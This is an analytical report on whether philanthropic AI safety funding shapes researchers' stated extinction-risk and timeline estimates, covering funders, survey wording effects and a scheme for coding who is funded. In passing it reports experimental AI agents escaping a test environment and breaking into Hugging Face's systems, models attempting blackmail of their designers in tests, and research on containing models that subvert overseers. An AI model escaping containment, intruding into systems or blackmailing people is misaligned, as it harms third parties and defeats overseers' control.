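# Comparing AI Risk and Timeline Estimates of Funded and Unfunded Researchers

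## What a link between funding and views could mean

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. AI companies and governments pay for part of it. Much of the rest depends on a few philanthropic funders, who have their own views on how dangerous AI is and how soon very capable systems will arrive. Critics have noticed that the researchers these funders pay often agree with them. If grantees do give higher estimates of the danger than other researchers, or expect powerful AI sooner, it would still be unclear whether the money caused the difference. No published study appears to fully compare the views of funded and unfunded researchers, although surveys have measured parts of the comparison.

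A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. People in the field often call it p(doom). A timeline estimate is a stated date, or a probability by some date, for AI that matches or exceeds humans at a defined range of tasks. Someone may expect such AI within five years and still think it will turn out fine. Funding could therefore affect either estimate without affecting the other.

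### The funders and their share of the field

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It investigates and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 to give away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on the advice of part-time evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 and made small grants, many to individuals. All three have roots in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can.

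The fullest recent tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a grantmaking platform and appears in its own list, and it describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information. These are the funders for which it gives a 2025 figure:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
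| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2M | $4M |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent. That share is rough because some grants appear in two rows, others are missing from public databases, and some of the money didn't go to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the same total as the SFF row, $34.92 million, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, assigned only 86 percent of the money to AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI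 and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Using this narrower figure instead of Manifund's figure for Coefficient still gives a share of 69 percent.

New funders are making funding less concentrated. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give the field $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Manifund's full list for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, a little over half of it from Coefficient. But the money is less dispersed than the names on the list suggest. Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he also donates to Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders pool their decisions. The LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026, and a Transformative AI Fund took its place. *Closing the LTFF, Spending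 Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers had built large programmes of the same kind.

A bigger change in funding may be coming. Early in 2026, the AI news outlet Transformer estimated in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that pledges by the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time, nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder.

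### The accusation and the funder's reply

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford University, published an investigation alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. The investigation started with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development, and two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an inquiry into the incident. The Review examined the funding of the organisations involved, naming SFF as a supporter of Encode AI, which had helped with the letter, and both Coefficient and SFF as large donors to Redwood. It also listed past employers,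 forum accounts, friendships and a marriage.

The article does not report anyone's risk or timeline estimate, or compare people in the network with people outside it. The ties it traces would look the same whether the money caused the beliefs or the beliefs attracted the money. The article also closes by asking whether the concern for safety is sincere at all, which goes further than a charge of biased estimates.

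An older and simpler version of the complaint is that grant recipients depend on their funders. In July 2023 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, received over 90 percent of its funding via Open Philanthropy. Two months earlier the centre had sponsored a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The article gives no source for the 90 percent. If the figure is right, the centre had a strong reason to keep one donor content, but this doesn't show what its staff believed before the grants came. VentureBeat also quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who had written that such money "shaped the field of AI and its priorities". Her claim is about which topics get studied, and it could be true even if no researcher ever changed an estimate.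 Critics have raised a related objection to the funding of the AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers.

By November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was making the accusation too. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, quoted him on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered that effective altruism's ideas are strange enough for people to misread them in good faith.

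Coefficient Giving has given a first-hand account of its motives, though it is an interested party. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it wrote that a theoretical argument had long convinced it that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that evidence was now accumulating, such as models that tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. It sorted its grants under three aims. The first is to make AI's capabilities and risks more visible, so it funds tests of dangerous abilities and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. The second is to develop safeguards, such as Redwood's work on containing models that try to subvert their overseers. The third is to bring more people into the field through scholarships, courses and the mentoring programme MATS.

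In the same post, Coefficient acknowledged that it and Good Ventures make up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, asked other donors to correct its blind spots, and reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Tuna and Moskovitz also moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that this was partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The move addresses the suspicion that the donors profit from the policies they fund, but not the separate worry that grantees might shade their estimates to please them.

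### Five explanations of a gap

Suppose a survey did find that grantees are more worried, or expect powerful AI sooner. At least five things could have produced the gap.

Self-selection means that people enter the field because of views they already hold. People who think AI has a sizeable chance of ending civilisation have much more reason to drop other plans and work on the problem than people who find the idea silly. Lower pay strengthens this effect. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger noted that some of the people the organisation tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. Those who take the smaller salary probably include many who care a great deal about the danger. Self-selection would produce a gap between the views of funded and unfunded researchers even if funders chose among applicants by lottery.

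Funder selection is the tendency of funders to give money to people who already hold certain views. Funders are fairly open about what they look for. Manifund notes that Coefficient's call for founders of new organisations automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient's May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, described how its staff also identify a gap in the field, headhunt a founder and help to start the project. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), an evaluator at SFF, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he remained mainly focused on groups that help ensure AI does not kill everyone. None of these is a test of belief, but someone who puts the risk near zero is unlikely to write the winning proposal.

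A link could also arise through persuasion, if funding exposes people to arguments they find convincing. The case for catastrophic risk is long and unfamiliar, and most scientists have never had a working week to study it. Funders support programmes that give people that time. BlueDot Impact, a Coefficient grantee, had trained over 4,500 people in its online courses by October 2025. According to VentureBeat, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, traced his interest in the subject to 80,000 Hours, a careers programme with ties to effective altruism. Views and money could spread through the same community, which is close-knit enough for sociologists to study as a single group, without anyone giving a dishonest answer.

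Critics usually have in mind pressure on people to change their stated views to keep or win money. One funder supplies around 70 percent of the listed philanthropy, grants run out, and a Coefficient grantmaker acknowledged in the discussion under the recruiting post that money from anyone else is scarcer. Applicants can read the funder's opinions on its website, so they could feel this pressure without being told what to say. Mowshowitz, who has also helped allocate grants, called the need to keep justifying oneself to funders "a severe warping effect" on the work, and contrasted it with the unconditional support that lets him write as he likes. However, his complaint is about how people choose and present projects, and he gives no case of a misstated estimate. The direction of any pressure is also unclear. Berger wrote that he was at first sceptical that the AI work mattered as much as his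 colleagues thought, and that he had kept half expecting progress to slow. A grantee who wanted to please him then would have had reason to sound less worried, though the staff who chose the AI grants were more worried than he was.

Finally, grantees may know more. People who measure AI systems all day see the evidence before others do, and in that case the gap exists because everyone else has yet to catch up. Berger's letter supports this explanation to a degree. He reported that people with short timelines had predicted the past year much more accurately than he had, and that subject experts had recently beaten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) on the pace of AI progress. Although he runs the funder, he was admitting his own error, which makes the remark more credible. His evidence applies only to timelines, because estimates of extinction risk can't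 be checked against events in the same way.

All five explanations can apply to the same person. For example, a student who already worries about AI might take a BlueDot course and find the arguments better than she expected. A funder likes her application and gives her a grant. She spends two years testing models and learns things that few outsiders know, then raises her estimate slightly when she applies for renewal. A survey taken afterwards would record only her final estimate, not how much each explanation contributed to it.

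### The funding effect and the observed gap

The causal effect of funding on a researcher's view is the difference between the estimate she gives with funding and the one she would have given on the same day without it. No survey can collect both estimates, because she either has funding or doesn't on that day.

Call the funded answer Y₁ and the unfunded answer Y₀, and let E stand for an average over a group. A survey supplies the average of Y₁ among the funded and the average of Y₀ among the unfunded, and the observed gap is the first average minus the other. Now subtract and add back one quantity that nobody has measured, the average answer that the funded would have given without funding. The gap splits in two:

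E[Y₁ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | funded] + (E[Y₀ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded])

In words:

*observed gap = average funding effect among the funded + the gap that would have existed without funding*

The average funding effect includes every change that the grant caused in its recipients' answers. These changes may come from pressure, or from persuasion or learning that happened only because the grant paid for the recipient's time or brought them into a new office. A positive funding effect therefore doesn't prove corruption, since a grant that paid for two years of honest study could also produce one.

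Funded and unfunded researchers could hold different views even if the grantees had received no money. Researchers with certain views may be more likely to seek funding, and funders may be more likely to choose them. The two groups may also differ in the arguments they encountered and the knowledge they gained before the funding or independently of it.

The gap between funded and unfunded researchers' estimates is the sum of funding's effect and the difference that would exist without funding. This is true by arithmetic, so it doesn't show how large either part is. Funding could have no effect even if the gap is wide. It could also raise the risk estimates of researchers who would otherwise have been less worried than their unfunded peers, leaving no gap.

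This definition complicates the comparison in two ways. First, people who hope for a grant can also feel pressure, but they count as unfunded. If they also adjust their answers to please funders, the observed gap shrinks and the comparison understates the pressure. Second, "without funding" here means one person without a grant in a world where the funders still pay everyone else. People who never received a dollar may still have taken a BlueDot course, used Epoch's data or read Transformer. If the funders have moved opinion in the whole profession, as the Stanford Review's accusation implies, they have moved both groups, and a comparison between the groups could miss most of the effect.

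## What questions about risk and timelines measure

Two groups of researchers can give different estimates because they hold different views or because they answered different questions. Public debate about AI risk often confuses the questions. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents his remark alongside another 10 percent estimate, from more than 270 experts in a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. They were estimating the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion in the next five years, if nobody adds safeguards. Someone could give that catastrophe a 10 percent chance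 and still put the chance of extinction far below 1 percent.

The wording of a question can substantially change the answer. Anyone who finds a gap between the estimates of grantees and other researchers has to rule out wording as the cause before attributing the gap to funding.

### Four questions about extinction

Much of the evidence on wording comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times among authors at leading AI venues. In 2023 nearly every respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey prints all three. The general version is about the probability that "future AI advances" cause this outcome, with no time limit. The loss-of-control version narrows the cause to "human inability to control future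 advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

Respondents also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of very capable AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For this they had to assume that someone will eventually build such AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these answers for 2023:

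| Version | Time limit | Share answering 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 47% | 5% |
| Loss of control | None | 51% | 10% |
| 100 years | 100 years | 41% | 5% |
| Five outcomes ("extremely bad") | None | 38% | 5% |

The 100-year answers are consistent with the general ones, because a catastrophe within 100 years can't be more likely than a catastrophe at any time. The loss-of-control answers look odd because respondents rated that outcome slightly more likely than the general one. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity, so its probability can't exceed the general one. No respondent gave contradictory answers, since AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions to different people. With 1,321 answers to the general version and 661 to the loss-of-control version, chance alone could produce a four-point gap.

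These wording changes made little difference, and AI Impacts reasonably concludes that a median of at least 5 percent is robust to them. But all four versions combine extinction with other outcomes. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. A grantee and a professor might both answer 10 percent even if the grantee is thinking of human extinction and the professor of a permanent dictatorship run by machines.

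### Tasks or occupations

Timeline estimates are much more sensitive to how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 and full automation a 50 percent chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

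The gap has since narrowed from 69 years to 56. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the December 2024 survey, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the time businesses need to adopt the machines does not explain why full automation takes longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly describes the question as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

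Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. Respondents may also think that occupations involve more than tasks.

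AI Impacts estimated the same date in a third way, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it and projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The occupation question, which produced the 93-year estimate, is therefore the outlier, although this doesn't show that it's wrong.

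### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of every timeline question. It asked half of the respondents in how many years there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both forms yield three points on a curve of probability against time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

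In the 2023 survey, the 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away among people who supplied the years and 34 years away among people who supplied the probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a difference in the same direction. A person with settled beliefs would produce the same curve whether asked for years or probabilities. People may take a question about the next 50 years as a hint that 50 years is a sensible period to consider.

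ESPAI balances the two forms by assigning them at random, but a comparison of separate surveys would lack that protection. If one team asked grantees to name years and another asked general machine learning researchers to give probabilities, the grantees could appear to expect HLMI 17 years sooner even if the two groups agreed completely.

### Percentages or odds

Changing the form of the answer had a far larger effect in an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions. Karger and colleagues described the experiment in FRI's 2023 report on existential risks. When respondents answered in percentages, the median estimate was 5 percent. When respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of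 750,000.

According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents were college-educated members of the public, not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues say the question was about existential risk from AI, while Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, says it was about human extinction by 2100. The experiment changed the form of the answer and the examples at the same time, so the result can't be used to tell which mattered more.

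If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the ESPAI figures for extinction would mean very little. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that they would. It argues that a person who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0 or 1 percent, not 5, but this argument is weakened by the fact that FRI's typical graduate did type 5 percent. A better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. If a little reflection on rare events cut estimates to almost nothing, the people who had reflected most should give the lowest ones. AI Impacts also knew of no other study that had found the effect. There is still no test of both forms of the question on AI researchers.

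Wording that shifts everyone's answers equally doesn't change the difference between two groups' averages, but wording that affects the groups differently does. Safety researchers who have discussed p(doom) for years probably have a number ready, while a vision researcher who sees the question for the first time may rely on the scale it offers. The odds form might then lower her answer without changing theirs, which would widen the gap even though nobody's views or funding had changed. Asking both groups the question in more than one form would show whether this happens.

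### Questions about other people's answers

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts. A question in its first survey caused a dispute about whether the answers were probabilities.

Panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. FRI asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which FRI first announced as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

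Bouchard objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose, for example, that a panelist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. She thinks 80 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10 percent would choose it even if it didn't. Her expected share is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10, or 24 percent. Another panelist who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 24 percent of the panel to say it was, would give the same answer.

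Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, defended the method in the discussion below the post. He argued that a vague scenario has no official outcome, and that using the panel's later judgment to settle the question lets FRI reward accurate forecasts, but he agreed that the published results needed clearer wording. By 2 December 2025 FRI had changed the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

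Bouchard also objected to the lack of an option for less progress than the slow scenario, which included AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

FRI's correction makes clear what the 23 percent refers to. The method may still be a good way to score forecasters, but it is poorly suited to testing the effect of funding, because each answer combines a person's own expectations with her opinion of her colleagues, and grantees may differ from other researchers in either.

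### Averages, round numbers and log-odds

The choice between mean and median can create or hide a gap between funded and unfunded researchers. Estimates of extinction risk can't go below zero, but a minority of people give very high ones, which pull the mean upwards. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 80 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 19.6 percent. Portfolio reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the general extinction question in the December 2024 ESPAI. A few grantees with very high estimates could therefore raise their group's mean even if the typical grantee agreed with the typical unfunded researcher.

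Medians have a different weakness, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent. A fifth therefore chose something from 5 up to 10 percent, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5. A median stays at one popular number until enough answers change, then jumps to the next. The loss-of-control version of the question had twice the median of the general version, although the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or higher was only four percentage points larger. A study that reported only medians could make a trivial difference between grantees and others look twofold, or miss a real difference that didn't move the median to another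 round number.

Percentage points cause trouble as well. The step from 5 to 10 percent doubles the risk, and the step from 50 to 55 percent raises it by a tenth, yet both count as five points. Log-odds handle this better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

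For 5 percent, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19, and the log-odds are −2.94. For 10 percent, the odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9, and the log-odds are −2.20. Going from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.75 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds only 0.20 to the log-odds.

The log-odds scale also fits how evidence should change beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever a person believed before. An argument that doubles the odds takes one reader from 5 to 9.5 percent and another from 50 to 67 percent. The second reader moves almost four times as far in percentage points, but both move 0.69 in log-odds. If a year of funded study persuaded all grantees equally, their log-odds would all change by the same amount.

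An answer of 0 or 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so the analyst must replace it with a value such as 0.1 or 99.9 percent, and that choice can affect the result. Log-odds also give very small probabilities a lot of weight. The two medians in FRI's experiment are 13.6 apart in log-odds, about eighteen times the distance from 5 to 10 percent. Analysts should use log-odds for the main comparison, repeat it with different replacement values, and report the full spread of the original percentages alongside it.

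### Held views and stated views

Even a perfectly worded question records only a researcher's stated view, the estimate they are willing to give to a particular audience. This may differ from their held view, the estimate they privately believe and would act on. Pressure from a funder could change only the stated view, whereas persuasion would change both.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but tell him in private that they are afraid. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. This is one person's account, and it concerns companies, not grantees. If he is right, the risk estimates these people give in public are lower than what they believe. Critics of the funding network suspect that grantees, by contrast, state more worry than they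 feel.

Anonymity gives respondents less reason to overstate or understate their estimates. AI Impacts publishes ESPAI data without names, so employers and donors can't look up a respondent's answer. A grantee might still hesitate to answer candidly if she knew who was paying for the survey. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

Named estimates are tied to the speaker's reputation, and they come from people who chose to speak. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on filmed interviews with AI company staff, notes that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part. Speakers also choose which question to answer. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collected three named estimates of extinction risk: over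 10 percent within a decade, about 50 percent with no time limit given, and 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because their time limits and conditions differ, these estimates can't be averaged or compared with a survey median.

### A minimum standard

A fair comparison needs the same question, date, format and anonymity for every group. The question includes the definitions and everything respondents read beforehand, because a list of occupations may have affected the forecasts for full automation. The date matters because the ESPAI forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The format includes whether respondents give percentages or odds, and whether the question fixes the year or the probability. Anonymity has to be equal in practice, so that grantees have no more reason than anyone else to fear that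 a funder will see their answers. A comparison of grantees' public p(doom) figures with an ESPAI median would usually meet none of these requirements.

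## Deciding who counts as funded

Even a well-worded question is of little use if the analyst puts respondents in the wrong groups. A safety researcher can receive a funder's money as a grant in her own name, as part of her salary, as a stipend during training, or through an intermediary. The money may also have run out years before she gives her estimates. Being funded is therefore a matter of degree along several dimensions, and where the analyst draws the line can change the size of the gap between funded and unfunded researchers' estimates.

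### How the money reaches a researcher

Personal grants are the easiest to trace. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists one round's grants, including $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo for a PhD.

Salaries are harder to trace. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000 for FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. A grant like this goes to the organisation, so a coder has to find out who worked there at the time. The funder's share of the employer's budget matters too, because an organisation that gets 5 percent of its money from one donor can afford to annoy that donor. One way to combine personal grants and salary is to estimate how much of a person's income comes from the funding network:

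*dependence = (personal grants + salary × network's share of the employer's budget) / total income*

Suppose a researcher earns $60,000 from a lab that gets half its budget from the network, and $40,000 from a personal grant the network gave her. Her dependence is ($40,000 + 0.5 × $60,000) / $100,000, or 70 percent. This is an approximation, since a university lab might use the network's money to pay all of a postdoc's salary and none of the professor's.

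Some people receive money only while they train. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, an entry in a database of grant records, describes $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for stipends to programmers considering a move into AI safety. Someone who took the stipend and then found a job elsewhere has little reason to please the funder, but the programme may still have changed her views on AI risk.

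Money can also pass through other organisations. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000 via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and later sent another $50,000 the same way. Manifund lets people called regrantors decide how to give away a budget. BlueDot Impact, itself a grantee, started making grants in 2026. A researcher two steps away from the original donor may not know whose money she has, and if she doesn't, she can't be adjusting her answers to please that donor.

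### A coding scheme

A coder could record six things about each respondent as of the survey date:

| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Personal money | Current, past or no grant or stipend in her own name |
| Employer's money | Current, past or no grant to the organisation that pays her |
| Dependence | Under 10%, 10–50%, over 50%, or unknown |
| Route | Direct, or through a regrantor or another nonprofit |
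| Training | Whether she attended a programme that the network pays for |
| Prospects | Whether she has applied for network money or plans to |

An award counts as current if it is still running or, where the coder can't find an end date, if the funder made it in the previous two years. A person is funded if current network money supplies at least 10 percent of her income, formerly funded if she had such money only in the past, and unfunded if she never had any. The main comparison leaves out people with a smaller current share. If the share is unknown, the coder treats a person with a current grant as funded until more information is available. The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with stricter and looser ones. Only the respondent can say whether she hopes for a grant.

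A good test case is a May 2021 survey in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked researchers about existential risk from AI. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* lists the organizations he sent it to: MIRI, OpenAI, Google's AI lab DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy itself.

MIRI had received four general-support grants by then. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* covers the first two, $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy made the first despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, so a grant doesn't prove that donor and recipient agree. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists a third grant of $2.65 million. Open Philanthropy lists the 2020 grant as $7,703,750,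 but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750. Another donor may have paid the remaining $1.46 million, which a coder using only Good Ventures' records would miss.

The same funder helped launch CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a grant of $5.56 million over five years, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11.96 million over another five. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* also lists nearly $780,000 from SFF and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022. Open Philanthropy gave about 95 percent of these donations, but its share of CHAI's budget must be lower if the university or government agencies also contributed. Grants to other organizations can also support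 people at CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* describes $500,000 that another nonprofit received to support CHAI's interns.

OpenAI is a former grantee of Open Philanthropy. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, in a partnership that gave the funder's executive director a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant had ended by 2021, so someone who joined OpenAI that year was never paid from it. The coder therefore has to label individual people rather than organisations. The relationship has since partly reversed, because the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company, now funds AI safety.

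AI Impacts was not on Bensinger's list, but it shows how indirect money complicates the coding. By May 2021 it had received $182,000 from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists another $433,000 in five general-support grants up to that date, apparently all from SFF. A search of only the records of Open Philanthropy, the network's largest funder, would have found less than a third of the money AI Impacts received from the network.

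The scheme gives these results for May 2021:

| Organisation | Open Philanthropy's awards so far | Latest award | Route | Label for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $14.6M | February 2020 | Direct | Funded |
| CHAI | $17.5M | January 2021, for five years | Direct | Funded, share unknown |
| OpenAI | $30M | March 2017, for three years | Direct | Formerly funded if there before the grant ended |
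| AI Impacts | $182,000 | November 2020 | Mostly via MIRI | Funded, share unknown |

FHI had also received money from Open Philanthropy, whose *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records an award of $1,995,425. FHI's staff at that time were therefore at least formerly funded, but a coder would have to trace every later award to know whether they were still funded in 2021. Open Philanthropy's own staff need a separate label because they give out the money.

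### Looking for unfunded safety researchers

Of the six organisations on Bensinger's list, four had received money from Open Philanthropy and a fifth was Open Philanthropy itself. The sixth was DeepMind, where individual employees may still have had a personal grant or a funded internship earlier in their careers.

AI safety funders also support university labs and startups that might seem independent. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists $170,000 from SFF in 2025 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, and Open Philanthropy gave the AI company Conjecture $224,000 in 2023 and $223,000 in 2025. Manifund counts 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, 89 by SFF and 234 by Manifund itself, not including the grants that Coefficient doesn't publish. A published grant is therefore good evidence that a researcher is funded, but because some grants are unpublished,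 not finding one is only weak evidence that she isn't.

The remaining researchers have funders and incentives of their own. A professor on a government research grant depends on panels of other scientists for her funding. If most of them consider extinction from AI far-fetched, she has reason to sound less worried than she is. Staff at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute depend on ministers. Their institute would lose much of its purpose if AI looked harmless, but a government trying to attract AI investment may not welcome alarming estimates.

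Employees of AI companies have salaries and often shares to protect. Talk of extinction invites regulation, while the promise of powerful AI within a few years helps to attract investors, so their incentives could both lower their risk estimates and shorten their timelines. Those on safety teams also have a reason to stress the danger, because it justifies their budget. Self-funded researchers have no employer to please, but some depend on readers or hope for a grant later. Few people can afford to work unpaid, and those who do may be unusually worried.

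The best match for the network's grantees may be researchers funded by a philanthropist outside it. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made 27 AI safety grants in 2025. According to Manifund, the foundation's wider AI portfolio focuses more on beneficial uses and faster progress. Its safety grantees also received philanthropic money for safety research, so comparing them with the network's grantees would keep the experience of being funded roughly constant while changing the funder. But 27 grants are a small sample, and some recipients probably have network money as well.

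### The organisations that do the measuring

The organisations that survey opinion on AI risk are grantees too. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts worth $1.51 million. One of them, for $345,000, was for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* dates it to August 2023, two months before that year's survey. Longterm Wiki also lists a $250,000 grant for rerunning the survey, dated June 2022, from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. Grace and colleagues name only Open Philanthropy and SFF in their funding statement, and the FTX money may never have arrived. These records don't show whether funding influenced the survey results.

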